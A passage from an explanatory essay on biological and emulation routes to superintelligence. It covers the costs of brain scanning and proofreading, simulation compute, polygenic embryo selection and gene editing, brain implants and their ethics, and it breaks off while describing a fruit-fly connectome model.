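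### Scanning 86 billion neurons

The finest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, and the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To trace them, researchers need images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 nanometres on a side. A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, so an image of the whole brain would contain about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels.

Electron microscopes are the established tool for scanning brain tissue. Technicians stain the preserved tissue with heavy metals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and scan each slice. The fastest microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan in parallel, and each machine captures between 100 and 200 million voxels a second after allowing for downtime and sample changes. One machine would take about 190,000 years to scan a human brain at the higher rate and twice as long at the lower rate. Zanichelli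 and colleagues cite an estimate within that range: 30,000 microscopes working for a decade, or 300,000 machine-years.

Scanning has become much faster since 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that some microscopes of that time would need on the order of 2,000 years to image 10 cubic millimetres. A 91-beam machine could scan the same number of voxels in about 15 months. But an advanced instrument costs between $500,000 and $10 million, so 30,000 of them would cost between $15 billion and $300 billion, excluding running costs.

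Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue before imaging it. Technicians embed a slice in a gel that swells in water and pulls the structures inside it evenly apart. After a 16-fold expansion in each direction, an ordinary light microscope can make out details about 20 nanometres across. A whole human brain expanded this much would fill nearly 5,000 litres. Light microscopes also show colour, so researchers can stain particular proteins to identify types of synapse, which they can rarely do from an electron microscope's greyscale images.

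So far the method is slow at this level of detail. The LICONN technique imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in six and a half hours. At that pace, a human brain would take about 900,000 machine-years, several times longer than with electron microscopes. But LICONN used a standard, fairly cheap microscope that wasn't designed for speed. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, captures 946 million voxels a second and costs at most $250,000, but its images are too coarse to trace dense wiring.

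A microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's detail would take about 16,500 years to image a human brain once, less than a tenth of the time an electron microscope would need. If researchers needed ten passes to photograph different sets of coloured labels, 16,500 of these microscopes, costing about $4 billion, could finish in ten years. Nobody has built such a microscope or tried expansion on anything close to a human brain.

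### The cost of checking the map

Once the images exist, software has to follow each neuron from one slice to the next. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two separate ones. If each slice is 20 nanometres thick, a nerve fibre one millimetre long passes through about 50,000 images, so the trace can go wrong even if errors are rare in any one image. People then have to find and correct the mistakes, which is called proofreading.

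Proofreading has long been the largest expense of mapping a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that checking the local branches of one large neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, or $400 at $10 an hour. In 2024, researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of a brain. Their software had identified about 16,000 cells, but people had fully checked only 104.

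Even for a mouse, estimates of the total cost differ widely. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate more than $1 billion. A 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimates $7 billion to $21 billion (cited in Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026). A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so the first estimate comes to at least $14 per neuron and the second to between $100 and $300.

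Both figures predate PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research whose neural network was trained on thousands of human-checked neurons. When the software would join two fragments, the network checks whether the result looks like a real neuron, and rejects many errors that a person would otherwise have to catch. On high-quality images, this raised proofreading speed 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. If those are hours of human work paid at $10 each, proofreading a mouse brain would cost only about $75 million.

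A human brain is about 2,400 times larger by volume than a mouse brain. At the same rate, proofreading it would take about 18 billion hours and cost about $180 billion. PATHFINDER therefore comes close to solving the problem for mice, but not for people unless later versions remove most of the remaining human work. They might, because every correction a proofreader makes can become training data.

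E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers use viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, and each neuron makes a different combination of them. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 262,144 possible combinations. Two fragments that show the same combination after staining and expansion probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is damaged or missing. In a small block of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with this method as with single-colour labelling.

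A human brain would need more markers. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, about 10 million of its 80 billion neurons would still share both a barcode and a synapse with another neuron if 25 markers were used, though their positions would help tell some of them apart. Delivery is the bigger problem. A recent virus given through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. The cells also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a human donor would need the treatment before death, which makes barcoding much harder to use in people than in mice.

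Estimates of the total cost depend mostly on what they include and how much proofreading they assume.

| What the estimate covers | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Buying light microscopes | ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's detail; ten passes in ten years | About $4 billion |
| Buying electron microscopes | 30,000 machines at $0.5–10 million each | $15–300 billion |
| Proofreading | PATHFINDER's speed; $10 an hour | About $180 billion |
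| First complete human map (Schons) | Proofreading almost automatic; current equipment prices | About $100 billion |
| Each later map (Schons) | Microscopes already paid for | Tens of billions |

The $4 billion figure excludes preparing the tissue, running the microscopes, storing the images and checking the results, so it is a minimum for one part of the job. Schons's $100 billion estimate covers the whole map, but it may be too low even on its own assumptions. It is 1,000 times the expected cost of a mouse map, but a human brain has 2,400 times as much tissue to scan. For a complete human map to cost about $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to fall to one cent. In recent projects on small animals, it was about $100.

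Storage looks more manageable. At two bytes per voxel, the raw images would fill 2.4 million petabytes, about 15% of the digital storage that analysts expected the world to have in 2025. But a method developed for electron microscope images shrinks them up to 128-fold without harming the tracing. That would reduce the total to about 19,000 petabytes, which the largest data centre operators could hold.

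### Running the copy

The finished model is far smaller than the scan because it keeps only each neuron's properties and connections. For a network of simple firing neurons, the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per connection in each update, and 1,000 updates a second. That comes to 10¹⁹ operations a second, although the roadmap's table gives 10¹⁸. Schons also estimates about 10¹⁹, along with 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 20,000 GPUs.

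The 2025 report puts the computation needed lower. Its estimate is at most 4 million operations a second for each mouse neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Even for simple neurons, estimates from overlapping groups of researchers differ about 30-fold. Either amount is within reach of existing hardware. The Colossus cluster, which the AI company xAI built from 100,000 GPUs, could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second.

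Memory is a tighter limit than computing power. By the report's figures, a single modern GPU can do the calculations for a simple model of a mouse brain. But the model takes up 1 to 2 terabytes and the GPU holds only 0.288 terabytes, so running it takes four to seven GPUs. If each human neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes, as each mouse neuron does, a model of a human brain would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 GPUs and leave most of their computing power unused.

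Moving the data is harder than storing it. Many simulations update every neuron and synapse every tenth of a millisecond. To run a 2-petabyte model in real time, the processors would have to read all of it 10,000 times a second. If 20,000 GPUs shared the work, each would have to read a petabyte a second, far more than its memory can deliver. Signals between neurons on different GPUs also have to travel through cables, which are slower still. Programmers can reduce this traffic by updating a connection only when a neuron fires, since many neurons in the human cortex fire only a few times a second.

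Newer chips help brain emulation less than their peak calculating speed suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak calculating speed has tripled, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates multiply calculating speed by about 59,000, memory speed by 110 and link speed by 29. A forecast based only on operations per second will therefore give too early a date for emulation.

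All these figures are for simplified neurons whose connections don't change with long-term learning, so such an emulation could not form lasting memories. If an emulation also had to reproduce the electrical behaviour of every part of every neuron, the roadmap's estimate would rise to 10²² operations a second, about 100 times Colossus's theoretical peak.

### The largest simulation so far

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. The model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Schons reports that it covered about five minutes of brain activity, which would take about ten hours at the slowest speed. It was slow mainly because the GPUs had to wait for signals from one another.

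The simulation showed that existing hardware can hold and update 86 billion simple neurons, although each had only about 550 synapses, perhaps a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. The GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, which is modest by current standards, so a newer cluster could hold a network with more synapses per neuron.

It is much weaker evidence about brains, because the researchers had no wiring map to copy. They inferred the connections from scans of a team member's brain. The scans divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing about two million neurons on average. They showed roughly how strongly one cube connects to another, but not which neurons connect, so the computer filled in those links using statistical rules.

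The team then adjusted the model until its activity resembled a real scan of a person looking at pictures. The correlation was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. These correlations are limited evidence that the model is wired like the brain, because a scan of this kind averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and many different wiring patterns could produce the same average. The model could also predict, to a moderate degree, how people rated the emotional content of the pictures, but it did not speak, plan or learn a job.

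Zanichelli and colleagues would call this a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs. An emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause those outputs. Schons argues that a true emulation must include at least a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, some cells other than neurons, chemical influences such as hormones, and wiring that changes with experience. No existing model of any animal includes all of these.

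### A generic human or a particular person

Sandberg and Bostrom treat emulating a particular person as a more demanding goal than building a generic human emulation. A generic emulation would show the normal range of human behaviour and be able to learn as people do. An emulation of an individual, which is what people often imagine, would also have to keep most of that person's memories and skills. Their roadmap leaves aside whether either would be conscious, which doesn't matter for a takeoff because a takeoff depends only on what the emulation can do.

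For a generic emulation, researchers could take the wiring from one donor and the behaviour of each cell type from many others, and fill a damaged area with typical connections. In a copy of one person, the same repair might erase something that person knew. The scan would also destroy the original brain. Magnetic resonance imaging is the only non-invasive method that Sandberg and Bostrom considered possible even in principle. Because water molecules drift during the scan, it cannot resolve details finer than about 8 microns in living tissue, which is hundreds of times too coarse for emulation.

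Recordings of a person's life would not be an adequate substitute. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that a lifetime of recorded experience amounts to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and describing each one takes many bits because the description must specify which two neurons it joins. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make up an answer.

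Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. He estimates that the first will cost tens of billions of dollars, and warns that the cost could easily be ten times higher. His base estimate is lower than his estimate for a wiring map alone at current equipment prices, so he presumably assumes that those prices will fall.

A generic emulation would be less useful at first than a copy of a trained scientist. It would have a human capacity to learn, but its makers might have to educate it from scratch. At the Fudan model's slowest speed, twenty years of schooling would take about 2,400 years. If a copy of a working engineer kept the engineer's skills, it could start improving the emulation software immediately.

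## The case for enhancing human brains

Emulating a brain requires rebuilding all of it in a computer, whereas biological enhancement starts with a brain that already works. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that this makes emulation harder and riskier.

He argues that all progress depends on people's ability to notice, remember, invent and judge, so better brains would help with every hard problem at once. He cares most about AGI, which he believes will destroy humanity's future unless people learn to build it safely. He thinks this will probably require solving philosophical problems too hard for anyone now alive to solve in the decades available. He therefore wants many people who are seven standard deviations above average in intelligence. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so his target is an IQ of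 205. That would occur naturally in about one person in a trillion, and only about a hundred billion people have ever lived.

Other supporters have more modest goals. Bostrom wants more competent people in charge when machines overtake humans. In the essay *How to Make Superbabies*, a recent advocate looks forward to children who could do Nobel-level research, live decades longer than their peers and rarely suffer from depression, and complains that the scientific establishment refuses to discuss the idea seriously.

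Enhancement could also lead to further enhancement. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview suggests that a first gain of two standard deviations would be enough, because the people who had it would invent stronger methods. Benson-Tilsen replies that even an adult who became that much smarter overnight would need perhaps ten years to master the field required for the next step. If the method works only on embryos, they would have to grow up first. On this estimate, each cycle of this biological counterpart of recursive self-improvement would take at least a decade.

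Smarter people might or might not make AI safer. In MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, suggested that the strongest form of embryo selection might be the only enhancement technology, apart from brain emulation, powerful enough to change the odds of a safe outcome. It could not tell whether the odds would rise or fall. A smarter population might be wiser, but work on AI's abilities is easier to divide among many people than work on its safety, so more talent might speed up abilities more than safety. That argument is weaker if enhancement produces a few extraordinary thinkers instead of many good engineers, since extraordinary thinkers would help most with work that can't be divided. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2025) expects enhancement to lower the risk, but he invites counterarguments and acknowledges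 that he might talk himself out of working on it.

### How embryo selection works

The simplest genetic method adds a few steps to in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic collects a woman's eggs and fertilises them. A few days later, a technician removes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. Software turns each result into a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The clinic then transfers the embryo with the highest score to the womb and freezes the rest in case the first attempt fails.

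Estimates of each genetic variant's effect come from studies that compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results or years of schooling. Each variant has a very small effect, but together they predict some of the difference between people. Embryos from the same couple differ because each inherits a random half of each parent's variants. Their predicted IQs cluster around a value that depends on the parents, and embryo selection means choosing an embryo from the upper end.

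Two numbers determine the expected gain over an embryo chosen at random:

expected gain = *m*(*n*) × *s*

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and *m*(*n*) is how far the largest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, measured in standard deviations. With two draws it is 0.56 on average and with ten it is 1.54. The other number, *s*, is the spread of predicted IQ among the embryos. Full siblings show half the genetic variance of the whole population, so

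*s* = 15 × *r* × √½

where *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ. Researchers usually state a score's accuracy as *r*², the share of the variance in IQ that it explains.

The best-known estimate comes from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their article, they used a spread of 7.5 IQ points, which gives a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos. By the second equation, a spread that large requires a score that explains half of all variance in IQ. The table compares that score with weaker ones.

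| Embryos | *m*(*n*) | Gain if the score explains 50% | 20% | 10% | 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.9 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 7.1 |

Adding more embryos soon stops helping much. A hundredfold increase, from ten to a thousand, only about doubles the gain, because each further step into the tail of a bell curve is rarer than the last. Improving the accuracy of the score used to select embryos also has diminishing returns, though milder ones. The score has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

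### How well the scores work within families

A score that explains 10% of the variance among strangers may predict less accurately among siblings. If parents with certain variants also tend to own more books, for example, the score will partly reflect the effect of the books. This improves predictions across families but doesn't help in choosing between embryos that would grow up in the same home. If the correlation within families is 88% of the correlation among strangers, the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos falls from 5.2 points to 4.5.

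In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested the theory with simulated embryos. They took the genomes of 919 young Greek men, paired them at random as if they were couples, and simulated ten or fifty children for each pair. Their polygenic score explained 4.3% of the variance in the men's cognitive test results. The best of ten embryos came out about 3 points above average and the best of five about 2.5, close to the 3.4 and 2.6 in the table. They write that a thousand embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain of ten, which matches the rough square-root rule they use. The exact values of *m*(*n*) give 2.1. Either way, the gain grows slowly once a couple has ten embryos.

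Scores have improved since then. Researchers at a company that sells one evaluated it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The score's correlation with test results was 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 within families. The test takes a few minutes, and people who take it twice often get different results, so the measured correlation understates any real effect. After correcting for this and adding a second sample of American children, the researchers estimated a correlation with underlying ability of about 0.45 within families. That would explain 20% of the variance and mean a gain of about 7 points for the best of ten embryos, or 5.5 for the best of five.

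The company didn't disclose how it builds the score, so outsiders can't verify its accuracy. One of the three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless the company did so. The researchers also ran their checks on a second score, built from public data, and report that the general conclusions held.

Critics of the industry start from lower numbers. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a large study of siblings to put the most that any such score could explain within families at 14%, and gives 4.9% for the best published score at the time. At 14%, the best of ten embryos would gain about 6 points. The company's 20% exceeds this limit only because it is corrected for noise in its test; the uncorrected figure was about 13%. If the tests behind the 14% were similarly noisy, the two sides mostly disagree about whether to make this correction.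 It seems right in principle, because parents care about a child's ability and not its luck on one short test, but it is also the most generous part of the company's estimate.

All these figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child. Often it fails to survive freezing, fails to implant or is miscarried, and the clinic moves on to the second or third best. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous researcher Gwern modelled these losses for two real groups of IVF patients. With a 2016 score, choosing the best of ten embryos should have added 3 points, but the modelled gain averaged only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. If the losses are the same today, a score good enough to add 7 points in theory would add between about 1 and 1.6 in practice. Couples with many healthy embryos would do better.

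For any one family, the outcome is mostly luck. Karavani and colleagues considered a case with average parents, ten embryos and a score that explains 15% of the variance in IQ. The selected child's expected IQ was 106, but 95% of such children should fall between 88 and 125, and about a quarter would still be below average. The researchers also studied height, which is much easier to predict than IQ, in 28 real families with up to twenty grown children each. In most of those families, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

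A small rise in average IQ can still matter at the top of the distribution. If the average rose by 5 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of children above 145 would nearly triple, from about 1.4 in a thousand to 3.8. But Gwern doubts that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever go through IVF for this purpose, and a 5-point gain for a tenth of children raises the average by only half a point. By comparison, average scores rose by about 3 points a decade during much of the twentieth century without any genetic intervention, according to *SRG 4*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on enhancement. Embryo selection can't produce a takeoff by itself, and Shulman and Bostrom expected that, alone, it would have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

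### Making more eggs and repeating the selection

A typical IVF cycle yields about five usable embryos, because doctors can't safely collect many more eggs. Laboratories might get around this limit by turning skin cells into stem cells and the stem cells into eggs. A couple could then choose among hundreds of embryos. Gwern thinks this could bring gains of one or two standard deviations in practice. The table suggests a smaller gain with the scores now in use, about 12 points from a hundred embryos. The total cost of testing also grows in proportion to the number of embryos, while the gain hardly increases.

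Repeating the selection gets far more out of the same technique. Shulman first described this in 2009 under the name iterated embryo selection, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The procedure has four steps:

1. Test a number of embryos and pick those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs.
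3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up, then let a final embryo develop into a child.

No one has to be born between rounds. Shulman and Bostrom supposed that the second step could take six months or less, so ten rounds might take about five years, compared with about 250 years for ten human generations. In *Last Invention Part 2*, Ilic reports Bostrom's estimate that ten rounds would produce a gain of about 130 IQ points. This is the basis for the statement in *SRG 4*'s summary of the chapter that genetic methods might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

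The estimate assumes nearly perfect genetic knowledge. With a score that explains 20% of the variance, ten rounds at 7.3 points each would give at most 73 points. The true figure would be lower, partly because each round uses up some of the variation. Once every embryo carries the better version of a gene, selection can't improve that gene further. The score also becomes less accurate with each round. Most of the variants in it are markers that people inherit along with the variants that have an effect, and each new round of sperm and eggs reshuffles the chromosomes and separates some markers from those variants.

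Benson-Tilsen makes a similar calculation with a published score that explains a little over 12% of the variance. Selection strong enough to raise the score by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by at least a third as much, or about 50 points. This would be an enormous change, and he considers it good enough to begin with, but it is less than half of his target of seven standard deviations of IQ. Reaching that target at the same accuracy would require raising the score by about 21 standard deviations.

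The obstacle to starting is the lack of a reliable way to make human sperm and eggs from stem cells, rather than the imperfect scores. Benson-Tilsen attributes the difficulty to the epigenome, the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. Natural sperm and eggs carry marks that let an embryo develop normally. A laboratory-made cell can have an excellent genome but the wrong marks, and researchers don't fully understand which marks are right or how to put them in place. He calls this the main bottleneck for any method that builds a genome in a dish.

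The solution is hard to forecast because stem-cell biology has no equivalent of Moore's law. In his survey of the field in 2016 and 2017, Gwern estimated that iterated selection was more than ten years away, and possibly decades, at a cost of between $1 million and $100 million. He also pointed out that it might never be developed. People had long expected human cloning, but as far as anyone knew, nobody had done it.

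If the process starts with one couple, later rounds cross close relatives, which brings out harmful recessive variants. Avoiding this requires either a large pool of donors or using much of the selection to remove those variants. With many donors, the child is less closely related to the parents who raise it, which could limit demand. However, many families could share the cost of one expensive batch of optimised embryos.

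### Editing genes in embryos and adults

Selection can only choose among genetic variants that the parents or donors already have. Editing changes the variants directly, so in principle it needs only one embryo. It is usually done with CRISPR, a molecular tool that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it.

Relying on genetic markers is a serious problem for gene editing. Embryo selection can use them because an embryo that inherits a marker usually inherits the nearby causal variant too, but editing the marker alone does nothing. To raise anyone's intelligence by editing, researchers would have to know which variants are causal, and for cognitive ability they mostly don't.

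Laboratories would also have to make many edits safely. Suppose that each correct edit adds a fifth of a point. A gain of 15 points then takes 75 edits, and if each has a 1% chance of doing damage elsewhere in the genome, fewer than half of the embryos would escape damage. When Gwern wrote, editing did not scale beyond a few distinct changes per embryo. Children from edited embryos already existed by 2019, and Karavani and colleagues mention the worldwide alarm that followed, but altering a gene or two is much easier than altering dozens. Laboratories could avoid some of the risk by editing stem cells and keeping only those without errors, but turning those cells into healthy embryos is still an unsolved problem.

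A more radical possibility is to write the whole genome chemically, with the preferred version of every variant. Gwern estimated that this would cost up to $1 billion and expected it to take decades.

Editing the brains of adults is attractive because nobody would have to wait for children to grow up, and because adults can consent. It first requires getting the editing molecules into a large share of the brain's billions of neurons, and current carriers don't reach most of them. The benefit would also be smaller than in an embryo, because many of the relevant genes are active only while the brain is forming, adults are past the periods when children learn most easily, and some cells would miss the edits. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the method is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. That would make an average person gifted and would be very valuable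 to science if it worked, but he doesn't think it is enough for the problem he wants to solve.

### What companies sell and how professional bodies have responded

Embryo selection is the only one of these methods that has become a consumer product. According to Gwern, the first child from an embryo screened with several polygenic scores was born in mid-2020. Companies mostly screen for disease. USC Dornsife reported that several were working with IVF clinics to screen for conditions such as diabetes, cancer and schizophrenia, and that one also offered to rank embryos by predicted education, household income and cognitive ability. The research it described found that the reduction in disease risk was usually very small and highly uncertain.

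Herasight, an American company, has been the most open about predicting intelligence. Its founders started it in 2023 to predict complex diseases and traits, including intelligence, and announced it publicly in 2025. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told Soufi, in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, that the outrage he and his colleagues had expected never came. The article is a friendly one in the biotechnology trade press, and a lack of outrage among customers and investors doesn't show that the public approves.

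Companies also combine many disease predictions into one number. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that Herasight promises most customers of its longevity index between one and four extra years of healthy life. In the article's test of the index on twenty embryos, the healthiest had a predicted gain of 1.66 years. Parents who choose by such an index can't also choose the embryo with the highest IQ score, unless the same embryo ranks first on both, so real customers will usually get less than the full cognitive gain.

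Clinics don't offer polygenic embryo screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready for that, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a literature review. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* notes that patients in some countries can buy it anyway. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* objects that the scores are more informative about populations than about individuals and work best for people who resemble those in the original studies. These objections aren't specific to intelligence, but they would apply more strongly to it, because the best published scores for height explain several times as much variance as those for intelligence.

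### Connecting brains to computers

A brain–computer interface passes signals directly between a living brain and a machine. Existing implants restore lost abilities. They relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, let paralysed people move a robot arm or produce handwriting by thinking about it, and help some people who can't speak to communicate. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*, Sandberg called replacing lost function the present "killer app". He added that upgrading an implant would mean going to hospital to have something taken out of the brain, whereas upgrading a phone only takes a trip to a shop.

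Supporters of brain-computer interfaces as a route to superintelligence start from the low bandwidth between people and computers. Someone with a phone already has access to far more memory and calculation than any brain contains, but has to use it by reading a screen and typing with their thumbs. *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a slide presentation, argues that the computer at first contributes much less to the combined mind than the brain does, because so little passes between them, but that its share grows as the connection widens, until it equals the brain's and then far exceeds it. In this account, the person experiences the whole process as a continuous extension of themselves, so the takeoff would be very gradual, at least from the inside.

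Bostrom doubts that a faster connection between brain and computer would help people much. The human retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. More data would do little for someone who can't think about it any faster. To benefit, the person would need upgrades to nearly all of the brain's machinery for interpreting information, which would amount to AGI, and anyone who had AGI could run it outside the skull. *SRG 4* also reports his doubts about sending thoughts from one brain to another, since each brain stores concepts in its own format.

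The reply is strong for input and weaker for output. People take in millions of bits a second through their eyes, but speaking and typing convey only a few bits a second of deliberate information. An implant that read intentions accurately could speed up the exchange between a person and an AI system, but it might only make the person a quicker user of an intelligent machine, not more intelligent. The slides end with market pressure pushing the combined mind towards pure silicon, so even on their account the biological part eventually hardly matters.

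Benson-Tilsen would instead use implants to connect brain tissue to brain tissue, because programmers don't know how to write code that would do useful work inside a thought, whereas neurons already work with other neurons. About half of the human brain consists of the long insulated fibres that link distant regions, compared with about a tenth in rodents, which suggests that long-range communication matters a lot for intelligence. Wires could add more of this communication. He estimates that a major effect would take over a million connections, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand, and electrodes tend to kill neurons where they are inserted. Linking two people might need a hundred times fewer connections, but he is less sure that it would help with the kind of philosophical problem he has in mind, because two people can already talk.

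Brain implants also require surgery, which carries risks. Bostrom cites a study of Parkinson's patients in which those with deep implants did worse than others on verbal fluency, attention and memory. A patient with a disabling illness may accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a large and certain gain in return.

### Side effects, unequal access and untested extremes

The oldest argument against tampering with intelligence comes from evolution. If a simple change would make people smarter without drawbacks, natural selection should already have made it, so any change that remains must have a hidden drawback or be one that evolution couldn't reach. Benson-Tilsen discusses this argument as Algernon's law. The argument has gaps, because evolution is slow and useful variants may still be spreading. It also favors traits that lead to more descendants, and a brain that needed more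 food or delayed having children might have been a handicap in the past without being one now. Many people also carry rare, mildly harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet removed, and Bostrom suggests "spell-checking" genomes to remove them.

In the company's sibling study, the brother or sister with the higher cognitive score tended to have more education, slightly better health and slightly lower neuroticism, and the researchers found no substantial harmful side effects. At least for small differences, these results count against the fear, raised by one reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview, that selection would produce brilliant but deeply depressed people. Clinics can also score embryos for many traits together and avoid choosing one whose higher predicted intelligence comes with worse predicted mental health.

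Unequal access is a harder problem because it would remain even if the technology worked. Another reader of the overview was terrified by its list of methods, expecting that only a small part of the world would get them and that the gap between rich and poor would widen. Simple embryo selection is modestly priced by the standards of fertility treatment. In 2016 Gwern estimated that it added $1,500 plus $200 per embryo to the price of IVF, or $3,500 for ten embryos. But the stronger methods would divide a society. Gwern expects that if only today's IVF patients selected for intelligence from hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate the next generation's elite positions.

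Ancestry is a barrier as well as cost. Most people in the genetic studies have European ancestry, and the scores predict less well for everyone else. The company's score kept about 66% of its effect in African Americans, so a 7-point gain would shrink to under 5 for the same fee. Larger studies of other populations would narrow this gap, and governments could pay for treatment, but both would take deliberate effort.

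Some people oppose enhancement for reasons other than how it would be distributed. Karavani and colleagues note that the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century makes selection for intelligence especially controversial, and that most ethicists find the prospect deeply troubling. Benson-Tilsen accepts that an embryo can't consent. He replies that the same techniques could make the child exceptionally healthy, which would benefit the child but doesn't amount to consent.

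Supporters sometimes argue that enhanced people are inherently safer than machines. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that minds built like human brains entirely avoid the problem of aligning AI with human aims. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview disagrees, arguing that nobody knows how to greatly increase a mind's intelligence, even a person's, while keeping its values fixed. This is a minor concern for a gain of 5 IQ points, since people with an IQ of 105 aren't noticeably more dangerous than people with an IQ of 100. It becomes more serious the further enhancement goes beyond familiar levels of intelligence.

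The predicted gains are also uncertain. Every polygenic score is based on people within the normal range, and its makers assume that the effects of variants add up. That assumption works well within the normal range, but nobody knows whether a genome with thousands of favourable variants at once, a combination that has never occurred, would produce a mind as far above average as the sum implies. Animal breeding gives some encouragement. Breeders have moved traits such as the growth of chickens far outside their original range by accumulating small genetic effects, though many of those chickens also have bad legs and weak hearts.

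A breeder can correct such a mistake within a year or two, but with people the feedback would take most of a lifetime. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a call for research proposals, Benson-Tilsen lists the difficulty of iterating among the drawbacks of the reproductive methods he favours. Intelligence would also be hard to measure, because IQ tests compare people with one another and there is nobody to compare with someone at 205. He proposes to stop at seven standard deviations, which is already beyond anyone who has lived, because going further would add unnecessary risk.

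## Whether a wiring map is enough to reproduce a brain

Brain emulation starts with a map of dead tissue, and neuroscientists disagree about how much of the living brain's behaviour anyone can recover from it. Genetic enhancement avoids this problem because the brain grows by itself, so nobody needs to know in detail how it works.

Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist who helped lead the mapping of the fruit fly brain, expects wiring to explain a great deal. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, he describes recent fly models as the beginning of a new field, connectome-based brain simulation. On this view, a crude model of neurons is enough to get roughly the right behaviour if researchers know which neurons connect, how strongly, and whether each connection excites or inhibits. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia Research Campus, which maps fly brains, is more cautious, and points out in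 The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that such models leave out the physical properties of neurons, the chemicals that modulate their signals, and the body.

Nearly everyone agrees that wiring matters but isn't all that matters. They disagree about what else researchers must measure, and whether they can measure it once for each type of neuron or must measure it in every brain they copy. Experiments on animals and donated tissue could supply the missing values if once per type is enough. But if every brain needs its own recordings, human emulation faces a serious obstacle, because nobody knows how to record a whole human brain neuron by neuron.

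### From a map to a running model

The simplest recipe comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They turned a map of a female fruit fly's brain into a network of 127,400 neurons and gave every neuron the same properties. Each one accumulates input, leaks it away over time, and fires if its voltage rises 7 millivolts above its resting level. Two equations describe it:

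20 ms × d*v*/d*t* = *g* − *v*

5 ms × d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

Here *v* is the voltage above rest and *g* is the input still arriving from other neurons. When a neuron fires, its voltage returns to rest and it can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, *g* changes in each neuron it connects to:

change in *g* = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 mV

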